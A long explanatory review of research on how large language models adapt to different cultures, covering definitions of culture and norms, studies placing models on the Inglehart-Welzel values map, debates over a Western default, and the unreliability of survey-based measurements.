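# How AI systems adapt to different human cultures, and where they fail

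## What it means for an AI system to adapt to a culture

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting large amounts of human text. People in almost every country now ask the same few models for help. Many of their questions are about family, work and manners, where advice that serves a person well in one culture can embarrass someone in another. Cultural adaptation means that a model changes its answers to suit such differences. Research on it is fairly new. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that most of the test sets dated from after 2016.

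Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her uncle wants her to pay her cousin's university fees. She cannot afford it and asks how to refuse. She adds that the uncle paid for part of her schooling, and that nobody in her family says no to an elder outright.

An inflexible answer tells her that she owes no explanation, and that she should say directly that she cannot help and hold her boundary if he presses. That is sound advice in some families, but it doesn't take into account what she said about her own. Models do tend to give advice in this style. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares online community advice with the output of models such as Ministral and GPT-4.1-nano. It quotes model replies that recommend "an open conversation about boundaries" and couples counselling where community members told people that they could leave.

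A flexible answer uses what she wrote. It might suggest that she begin with thanks for the schooling, let her mother or an older relative raise the matter first, talk about her finances this year instead of rejecting the obligation to help, and offer something smaller, such as help with the cousin's applications.

Suppose she had left out the remarks about her family. The model would have nothing to adapt to, and a guess based on her name or spelling would be unreliable. In a reflexive answer, the model would point out that the usual advice to be direct assumes a family that sees a plain refusal as honest. It would ask how her relatives normally turn each other down and whether she owes this uncle anything, and give her a cautious draft in the meantime.

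### Culture, norms and values

By 1952, the anthropologists Kroeber and Kluckhohn had counted 164 definitions of culture (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, 2016). *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) avoids choosing among definitions by sorting culture into what people make, how they behave, and what they think or believe. A workable short definition is the shared practices, expectations and meanings of a group, though people can still dispute what they share. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) treats culture as a process in which people create meanings and argue over them, with power deciding some of the disputes.

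A norm is what people in a group expect others to do in a given situation, such as not opening a gift in front of the giver. The expectation matters more than the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people conform to a norm because they believe that others will follow it and that others think they ought to follow it too. The entry also cites a 1972 report that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of northern Uganda, went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer who only counted shared meals would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, when in fact the hunters were evading one.

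Values apply across situations, while norms concern specific actions, according to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values underlies many surveys. Schwartz explains in *Understanding values* (2022) that people rank their values and trade them off. His ten include self-direction, benevolence, conformity and tradition, and the niece may well hold all four. The same value can support different norms. Concern for the uncle's dignity might call for a frank answer in one family and an evasive one in another. A model could therefore match a country's average on a values questionnaire and still give poor advice on how to refuse someone there.

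Groups also contain people who disagree with the norms they live under, and people can misjudge how common that disagreement is. In a 1972 study cited in the encyclopedia entry, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A chatbot that passed on the norm as those landlords perceived it would have strengthened a norm that none of them agreed with. Norms can also change fast. Within a few decades, smoking in company without asking went from ordinary to rude. People also belong to several groups at once. Plum and colleagues give the example of the region around Luxembourg, where workers commute from France, Belgium and Germany and the right choice of language depends on the setting and the listener.

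### When a country stands in for a culture

Most studies of AI and culture use countries as their unit. This is defensible because schools, laws and media largely operate nationally, and the big opinion surveys report their results by country. *InsideOut* (2025) defends the practice by quoting Inglehart and Baker, who called the nation "a key unit of shared experience".

Country is a weak guide to people's values. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that had used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored cultures on dimensions such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Only 16 to 21 percent of the variation in values was between countries, and about 80 percent was within them. Occupation, sorted into just seven categories, accounted for roughly half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. For individualism, the best way to group people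 was by wealth. Richer people were more individualist than poorer people, largely regardless of where they lived.

Those figures describe the values people report on questionnaires, and the respondents were fairly young and well educated. Norms about greeting, giving or refusing may follow national borders more or less closely than values do. A modest difference between national averages can also matter a good deal to a company serving millions of people. But the figures do show that one person's values can't be inferred from their nationality. Test builders sometimes use groupings even broader than nations, and *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

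*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which models relied heavily on the country name. Wang gave two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, the profiles of real respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries and had the models answer 42 survey questions in their place. When the profiles held only sex, age and birth year, Qwen's country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding details such as education, income and political leaning brought no consistent further gain, and neither model could usefully predict how respondents from the same country differed. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries came closer to a country's real averages than the models did. Today's strongest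 models may well do better, but a system like these two would answer the niece as a generic citizen of her country, whatever she said about herself.

### Flexibility, reflexivity and the three levels

Flexibility means changing behaviour appropriately when the cultural context changes, which is harder than just changing it. In early 2026 an independent researcher, Jeripity Venkata, tested this in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* by putting ten dilemmas about family, work and faith to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I am from India". When a country was stated, all three models gave advice that favoured the group more and the individual less. For Japan, the advice was more group-minded than Japanese answers to the World Values Survey would predict. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes in the training text. That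 may be right, but the survey measure may be unreliable, since it uses only a handful of items, including attitudes to divorce and religion, and ranks Japan as more individualist than the United States. Whatever the explanation, a changed answer shows flexibility only if the change fits the people concerned.

Reflexivity means noticing that one's own assumptions are culturally particular or inadequate, and acting on that by asking, explaining or learning. The idea comes from training people, and *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of skills for language models, still defines it in terms of professional practice, as identifying and questioning one's own cultural assumptions, biases and privileges. Applied to a model, the term describes only behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. In an example from Dev and colleagues, a user asks for the best way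 to disagree with a boss in a meeting. The model should ask where, because a Dutch manager may welcome an open argument about the facts while a Japanese one may expect to hear the disagreement privately afterwards. They exclude questions that culture doesn't affect, such as the boiling point of water. Reflexivity includes recognising these cases and not asking about the user's background, which would be tiresome.

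A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might ask the niece a thoughtful question and then give the same advice whatever she replied. Another model might adapt smoothly to any country she named without ever signaling that it was guessing.

Researchers have used cultural "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" almost interchangeably, which makes their test results hard to compare. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) tried to define these terms using intercultural communication theory, the study of how people from different cultures deal with each other. They took three established models: Bennett's stages of sensitivity to difference, Earley and Ang's cultural intelligence, and Deardorff's process model of competence. They discarded everything about motives and feelings and kept what could show up in text.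 That left three levels, which they illustrate with a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague.

Awareness means that the model recalls correct information about Japanese apologies, forms of address and seniority. A quiz can test this, but a high score is evidence of awareness only. Sensitivity means that a single answer avoids the attitudes of Bennett's early stages, such as "people everywhere are basically the same" or "our way is more advanced". It also means not turning facts into stereotypes. Japanese workplaces do value formality, but a model that presents this as a rule for every firm, region and generation fails at sensitivity. Competence means that the model adjusts over several turns. If the user later mentions that the Japanese colleague they are apologizing to is an old friend, the model should revise its draft, and only a test with more than one turn can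 show whether it does.

Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge the scheme's limits. The levels overlap in practice. The theories behind them were developed in the context of workplaces, education and postings abroad, so they describe an outsider learning the ways of others, whereas the niece is an insider who knows her family's rules far better than any model and wants help acting within them. The scheme also has no separate level for recognizing what one does not know and finding it out before answering, a skill the team calls understudied. This skill is close to reflexivity, and closer still to what other researchers call meta-cultural competence, the ability to detect an unfamiliar culture and learn it quickly.

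### Where cultural behaviour enters a model

The earliest influence is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly in English and a few other well-resourced languages. Plum and colleagues point out that such a model is far more likely to have been trained on text about Christmas than about Diwali.

In post-training, the next stage, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use preference optimization, where it learns to favour answers ranked higher by raters or under written principles. In the experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025), the example answers had the most influence on the values a model expressed. Standard preference training changed those values little afterwards, unless the answers being compared clearly differed in their values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026)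 reports that all five training sequences it tested amplified the imbalance of opinion in the data, at least on topics the data covered. A slight lean in opinion among the people who write the examples could therefore become a strong one in the product.

After training, a developer can add standing instructions, such as telling a bank's assistant which country its customers live in. The conversation also provides cultural information, which Dev and colleagues divide into explicit cues ("in Tokyo"), implicit cues (the language of the request, or the word "flat" for an apartment), and context (earlier messages or the user's location). The easiest intervention is to tell a model which culture to answer for, which researchers call cultural prompting. Researchers disagree about whether a sentence in a prompt can offset what the model learned in pretraining.

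### WEIRD people and the points in dispute

The term WEIRD, which recurs in that dispute, comes from psychology. Joseph Henrich and colleagues coined it, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, to describe the people on whom behavioural scientists had based broad claims about human nature. Their review, *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), found that such people are often outliers, in fields from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning. Researchers have continued to rely on them, and *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* cites US studies that put the WEIRD share of samples at 70 to 90 percent. Similarly, what seems neutral to an AI team in California may be unusual by world standards. But WEIRD describes a skewed sample that spans more than one culture. A pastor in Texas and a designer in Berlin could both qualify, and would probably advise the niece differently.

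The most basic dispute is whether models have a Western default. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared model estimates with survey answers on 150 everyday scenarios. The three main models' estimates varied only about half as much between societies as the survey answers did. This could reflect a Western default, but a model can also make all societies look too similar without making them look American.

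Some researchers think that the right context, such as a country, a language or a few facts about the user, is enough to bring out suitable behaviour in a model. Others reply that context shifts the model's default behaviour without removing it. A more radical objection from anthropology is that culture cannot be represented as a variable, because what an act means depends on layers of local circumstance that no label describes. Anthropologists call an account of those layers "thick description". Other researchers would rely less on stored knowledge and have models notice cultural differences and negotiate them with the user.

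Better measurement alone cannot determine how far a model should adapt. The niece may know exactly what her family expects and still want to refuse her uncle directly.

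## Whether models have a Western default

A model has a Western default if, when it has no information about a user's culture, its answers resemble those of people in Western countries more than those of people elsewhere. A test for this default has to leave the country out of the question. Branco, Silva and colleagues argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) that people don't begin their requests to a chatbot with "in Spain", so a test that does gives the model a cue it wouldn't usually have.

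Researchers disagree about what such tests show. Some gave models the questionnaires that social scientists use to compare countries and report that the models answer much like people in northern Europe and the English-speaking world. Others report that small changes in wording or layout shift the answers so much that a score mostly reflects how the test was written. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from GPT-4o and older models, so it partly describes how models answered up to early 2025 rather than how they answer now.

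### A model on the map of values

The most widely cited result comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. The team placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's map, which political scientists already used to compare countries' values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and sexual minorities. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

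Ten survey questions determine a country's position. Eight ask people how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how justifiable homosexuality is, how justifiable abortion is, and how proud they are of their nationality. The other two ask them to choose national priorities, such as keeping order or protecting free speech, and qualities children should learn at home.

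Tao and colleagues took 393,536 human responses, collected between 2005 and 2022, from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They used principal component analysis to reduce each person's ten answers to two scores, which are the weighted sums of the answers along which people differ most. People who say that God is very important to them also tend to be very proud of their nationality, for instance, so one score can reflect part of both answers. The two scores captured 39 percent of the variation in the data. The team converted them to the units of the published map (x = 1.81 × the first score + 0.38, and y = 1.61 × the second score − 0.01) and averaged them by country, which gave one point for each of 107 countries and territories.

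Each model then took the same survey. The team gave it the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and required it to reply with only a score. They repeated the ten questions with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", except with GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test the others. They converted the answers with the weights from the human data and averaged the results to give each model one point on the map. They measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance between a model's point and a country's.

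GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and GPT-4 to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand. All five models leaned strongly towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.

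The United States is not among the three nearest countries for any of these models, so on this evidence "Western" describes the default better than "American". The models were told to answer as an average human being, and most people live in Asia and Africa. A model that answers like a Finn may have a false picture of the average person, or it may ignore the role and give the answers its training made more likely. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but users would get a Western default in either case.

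Tao and colleagues offer three possible causes: English prompts, training text that over-represents some parts of the world, and the values of a development team in the United States. They also speculate that people's ratings during post-training may have contributed, because GPT-3.5-turbo, the first of the five models to go through that process, was much more secular than GPT-3. This fits the finding in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that post-training amplifies a lean in the data.

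### Wealth, shampoo and the average person

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared a GPT model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables from the World Values Survey. They sampled 1,000 model answers to each question to imitate a national sample. A clustering method, which groups the most similar profiles first, put GPT with the United States and Uruguay, and then with a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were furthest from GPT.

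The team then measured how closely GPT's pattern of answers matched each nation's. Across the 49 nations with a published score for cultural distance from the United States, the similarity fell as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. Atari and colleagues conclude that the model has a WEIRD psychology, probably because WEIRD people wrote most of its training text.

The study's own checks allow another explanation, that GPT may have resembled people in rich, well-connected countries, many of which happen to be Western. Its resemblance to a country's people correlated at 0.85 with both national income per head and the United Nations' Human Development Index, a stronger link than with distance from America. Taras and colleagues found something similar in people, whose individualism follows wealth more closely than nationality. Rich and Western countries overlap so much in the survey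 data that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Two further tasks went beyond opinions. In one, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two belong together. Psychologists call pairing hair with beard analytic, because both belong to one category, and pairing hair with shampoo holistic, because one is used on the other. WEIRD people tend to choose the category. GPT did too, over 1,100 runs with 20 such triads. Among 31 human populations, its results were closest to those from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other task, the researchers asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". GPT mostly listed personal traits and pursuits, as WEIRD respondents do, whereas people in many other societies more often mention a family tie or a social role.

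Atari and colleagues also report that GPT fell outside the range of all the human populations on two of the main dimensions of variation in the survey. A model's answers can therefore be closest to those of Western countries and still be unlike those of any of them.

### The same questions in English and Chinese

If English prompts caused the Western answers, prompts in another language should change them. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological measures in English and in Chinese to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Some covered social orientation, which is independent when people put their own wishes and goals first and interdependent when they put harmony and their ties to others first. The rest covered cognitive style, the contrast between analytic and holistic thinking.

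Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), an account from Lu's business school. The researchers collected 100 answers per measure in each language. When they asked for help choosing an advertisement, the models more often recommended a slogan that promised to protect "your family's future" in Chinese, and one that offered "your peace of mind" in English. When the researchers told a model in English to play a Chinese person, its answers moved towards its Chinese ones.

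This supports the idea that models absorb culture from text, but it complicates that of a single Western default. ERNIE, which has a Chinese developer, showed the same difference between the languages as GPT, so the default would then depend more on the language of the conversation than on the company behind the model. By contrast, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and of Baidu's ErnieBot and found that each largely reflected the culture in which its developers had trained it.

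Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that there was much of an effect. They tried to replicate Lu and colleagues' work with eight models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. They used 30 to 60 items per experiment, compared with 4 to 12 per task in the original. Language made almost no difference overall. It affected GPT-4.1 in two of the four main experiments and ERNIE in one, and no model leaned in the same direction across all of them. Sun and Wang conclude that the original pattern came from particular tasks and models.

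Their replication has weaknesses too. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. They also required a justification for every answer, which the original study had not done. In the experiment on how models explain people's behaviour, Sun and Wang told the model in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of instruction brings English answers close to Chinese ones, so the experiment was very unlikely to detect an effect of language. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish the reply, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

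### Reordered options and cover letters

Surveys of people work because most respondents already have some view and would give roughly the same answer a week later. It isn't obvious that the same is true of a model. Some of the ten questions on the values map also presuppose a human life, but a model has no nationality to be proud of and has never been asked to sign a petition.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind survey studies of models. Stability means a model's cultural leaning stays the same when a test changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. Extrapolability means a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective. The team tested all three on five leading models of the time: GPT-4o,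 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

The stability test used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four answer options and results from 15 countries. The format varied in two ways that don't change a question's meaning. In one version "Very important" was option 1 and "Not at all important" was option 4, while another version reversed the order. Separately, models had to answer with either the number of an option or its full text.

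To judge the size of the shifts caused by layout, researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how much the 15 countries differed from each other. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the shifts from layout alone were often larger. Reversing the options could therefore move a model's answer further than the typical gap between two countries' opinions.

That benchmark is a little strict. National figures average out individual quirks across many people, while each model contributes a single set of answers. People are also sensitive to the order of options, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how much order affects people's answers to these questions. But a researcher can say that a model is closer to Finland than to Iceland only if the model's answers shift by less than the difference between the countries, and here they often shifted by at least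 that much.

The second test of stability looked for cultural leanings indirectly, by having the five models choose between cover letters. The team took a sample from 813 cover letters for technology jobs and had GPT-4o rewrite them in pairs, with the same content but opposite tones, for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. One letter in a pair might sound individualist and the other collectivist. The models then chose the letter they preferred in 100 pairs per dimension. A preference for individualist applicants would show a cultural leaning in a decision that employers do hand to AI.

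The preferences changed depending on whether a model compared two letters or rated each alone, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the model had to give reasons, and whether the prompt called it a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking for two or three sentences of reasons had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on acceptance of unequal power. The number of points on the scale had small effects, none above 0.09.

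Khan and colleagues overstate their case when they call the change of role trivial. Their hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the career coach and the applicant had no such employer. A manager there might sensibly prefer a letter that takes a long view, and changing the role had its largest effect on that dimension. The large effect of asking for reasons is harder to discount. It is also relevant to the dispute over Chinese and English, because Sun and Wang asked for reasons and Lu and colleagues did not.

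To test extrapolability, or whether results on a few cultural dimensions extend to the rest, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then using every smaller set. Clusters based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension clusters hardly better than chance. The same was true of real survey results from people, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Still, a model's position on two axes is weak evidence for claims about its culture as a whole.

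To test steerability, the team asked models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. A prompt optimised by software on half of the questions lowered the ratio to 1.94. People from a different country were thus a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model prompted to represent it. Part of the gap may arise because a model has to pick a whole option, while a national average usually lies between two. Tao and colleagues had found that naming a country brought GPT-4o closer to the survey results for 71 percent of countries, so the two studies agree only that the method is imperfect.

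Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice can determine whether a model appears to favour some countries over others. An earlier study had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and had concluded that the model valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. A simple bias towards the West would have produced the opposite order. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, GPT-4o again ranked them on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

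Developers train models to say that all lives have equal worth, but a lean could still appear in a task that doesn't allow a neutral answer. The neutral answer is therefore not necessarily a more accurate sign of what a model values. The experiment does show that the forced choices alone are not enough to conclude that a model "values Pakistani lives most".

How a researcher gets an answer from a model also matters. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 items from the World Values Survey to four small open models. Some runs took the model's single most likely answer, as Tao and colleagues had. Others sampled many answers and averaged them, as Atari and colleagues had. Libovický measured the gap between two sets of answers as the average squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart,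 and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart.

When Mistral 7B reasoned step by step before answering, its sampled answers differed from Americans' by 0.022, about as much as Western countries differ from each other, so the model looked Western. Using its single most likely answer instead raised the gap to 0.188, almost three times the gap between Germans and Iranians, and the model no longer looked like any population.

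Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, and such links can differ between societies. The sampled Mistral answers closely matched the American average on individual questions, but the links between them were very different from those in Americans' answers. By Libovický's measure, the Mistral pattern was 1.62 away from the American one, while the human populations were at most 0.95 apart.

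### Noise and signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured this unreliability in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They repeated the map exercise, this time calibrated on 88 countries, with twelve models. Nine were small open models, including the Chinese Qwen2.5 and Yi and the Arabic-targeted AceGPT. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers they collected in May 2026.

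For each model and each question they measured two kinds of noise. Seed noise is the variation between ten runs of the same prompt with random sampling. Prompt noise is the variation across 30 versions of the instruction, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Both are standard deviations, in points on the question's own answer scale. Nguyen and Ahmad added the two and divided by the spread between the models' average answers to the same question:

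noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) ÷ spread between models

When Yi-6B rated whether abortion is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10, its answers had a seed noise of 1.48 and a prompt noise of 1.37, and the spread between models was 1.46. The ratio of noise to spread is therefore (1.48 + 1.37) ÷ 1.46 = 1.95. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answer exceeds the typical difference between models, so a single survey can't reliably tell that model from the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on homosexuality, the ratio is (0 + 1.23) ÷ 2.16 = 0.57. The zero understates the seed noise, which the researchers could not measure because Anthropic's interface had no seed setting.

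Of 117 valid model-question pairs, 49 (42 percent) had a ratio above 1. This is a high estimate, because adding the two kinds of noise assumes that they never partly cancel out. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Yi-6B's ratio on abortion would then be about 1.38, still above 1, but some borderline pairs would no longer be above 1.

Answers were noisiest on abortion, followed by national priorities, and steadiest on the qualities that children should learn. Large commercial models were not always more reliable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had one on only two. Answers with a low ratio could still be inconsistent. When Nguyen and Ahmad reworded the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 cases, though usually not by much.

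Changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model far on the map. The friendly prompts contained phrases such as "Feel free to openly share your view", and the combative ones included instructions to answer "directly and decisively". Mistral-7B moved by as much as 2.41 map units between tones, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues had measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

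Ten of the twelve models could be placed on the map. Under neutral wording their average positions were:

| Model | Survival to self-expression (x) | Traditional to secular (y) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
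| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | no position | no position |
| AceGPT-7B | no position | no position |

A model can be placed on the map only if it answers all ten questions, so Llama 3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions. AceGPT-7B did not answer the question about national pride under any of them, and sometimes refused others. Its developers had trained it further on Arabic text to serve Arabic speakers, so if the Western lean comes from Western text, it should have landed closer to the Arab countries.

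As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with the midpoint of the scale. This placed AceGPT near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't endorse that placement, but they do take the case as evidence against a simple explanation from training data. The evidence is weak because they asked a 7-billion-parameter model built for Arabic speakers about its values in English, and the missing answer may reflect safety training more than culture. AceGPT also gave a usable answer to the national pride question in five of ten runs in the separate test for seed noise, which used random sampling.

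Safety training makes models reluctant to answer the questions that separate countries most sharply, such as those on homosexuality, abortion and national identity. This is a general difficulty for this kind of survey, and rewording the questions can hide it. At one stage Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original question, and this became the noisiest item in the survey. When they restored the original wording, it dropped to sixth noisiest.

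### What survives the objections

There are strong reasons not to trust a model's exact position on the map. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 come from the same developer but are about 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o was from Jordan. Claims that a model is "Finnish", or that one company's model is more Western than another's, need far steadier measurements than these. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend dropping every question with a ratio above 1. This removes four of the ten questions for the median model, and more than half for three of the twelve models.

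But the noise-to-signal ratio tests whether models differ from each other, so it is little use for detecting a lean they share. If all twelve models had answered just like Swedes, with some random variation, the spread between them would have been close to zero and the ratios very high, despite a clear Western default. The 49 failures are therefore stronger evidence against rankings of models than against the claim that models in general lean one way.

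The critics' own data support Tao and colleagues on that claim. All ten models that could be placed on the map, including the four from China, fell in its self-expressive half. The changes in tone don't undermine this, because both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed answers further towards self-expression and secular values, on average across the models. Random or evasive answers alone are also unlikely to explain the pattern, since GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, "always justifiable", every time they gave a valid answer.

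Those tens also show why "Western" is only an approximate label. No country averages 10, because every respondent would have to answer 10. GPT-4o-mini's position of 6.05 on the self-expression axis reflects the same tendency to answer at the end of the scale. Some of the models' answers match those of liberal people in rich countries, but they are more uniform than any population's. The self-expressive half of the map isn't exclusively Western either, since it includes Uruguay. On these ten questions, asked in English, models lean towards the tolerant, individualist end of the human range and sometimes go past it.

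Which countries a model most resembles depends on the questions it is asked. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. The map's axes are also open to dispute. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the same two value dimensions with 225 scenarios in English and Russian, notes that the underlying index doesn't work the same way across cultural zones. It doesn't place models on a map of countries, because its score for a model is a share of the model's responses, while a country's score is a statistical summary of many people's answers.

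Results for everyday norms differ from those for values. In September 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reported that when questions about everyday behaviour didn't name a society, the models' answers were not distinctively close to the norms of the United States. This doesn't contradict the values map, on which the models' nearest neighbours weren't American either. A model may give firmly liberal answers about abortion but only vague, generic ones about how loudly people may talk on a bus.

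None of the ten questions on the map is about how to turn down an uncle. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations like the niece's. The replies about "boundaries" in *Recognition Without Authorization* are more direct evidence of the default she would encounter, although they come from a few small models.

Evidence on newer models is more limited. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) put the ten map questions to four of them (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) for 40 countries. It tested how well the models represent countries named in the prompt and whether they follow changes in those countries over time. A model could do both very well and still answer like a northern European when the prompt names no country. To check for this, researchers would have to ask these models the questions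 with no country named, in several wordings and languages, and add tasks in which a model writes advice instead of picking a number.

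## The view that the right context is enough

Some researchers accept that models have a default but don't think it limits them much. In their view, a model trained on text from all over the world should have learned how people in different places think, and its default is just what it produces when nobody asks for anything else. A user or developer who wants the model to use that knowledge only has to ask for it. Tao and colleagues connect their results with an earlier description of language models as "compression algorithms" of human culture.

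This approach is also practical, because anyone can add a sentence to a prompt and doing so takes almost no time or money. Switching the language is cruder, because Arabic, English and Spanish are each spoken in countries with very different values, and many people who have to write in English at work would still like to express their own values. Training a national model, as groups in Sweden and Japan have done or begun to do, takes resources that few organisations have.

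### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues repeated their ten survey questions for 107 countries and territories, this time starting with "You are an average human being born in [country] and living in [country]". The average distance between the model's answers and the country's real position on the values map fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o and from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, but only from 3.35 to 2.83 for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompt helped for 71 to 81 percent of countries, depending on the model.

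The prompt helped most in countries that were furthest from the model's default. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 units to 0.36. In the remaining 19 to 29 percent of countries, the prompt made no improvement or increased the distance. The distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

Naming a country in the prompt could do little to improve the match when the model's default answers were already close to that country's, since almost any change would move them further away. But a shift of more than two units is hard to dismiss. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to those of Finns, and naming Finland moved them away. The model's associations with the word "Finland" therefore don't match what Finns say in surveys.

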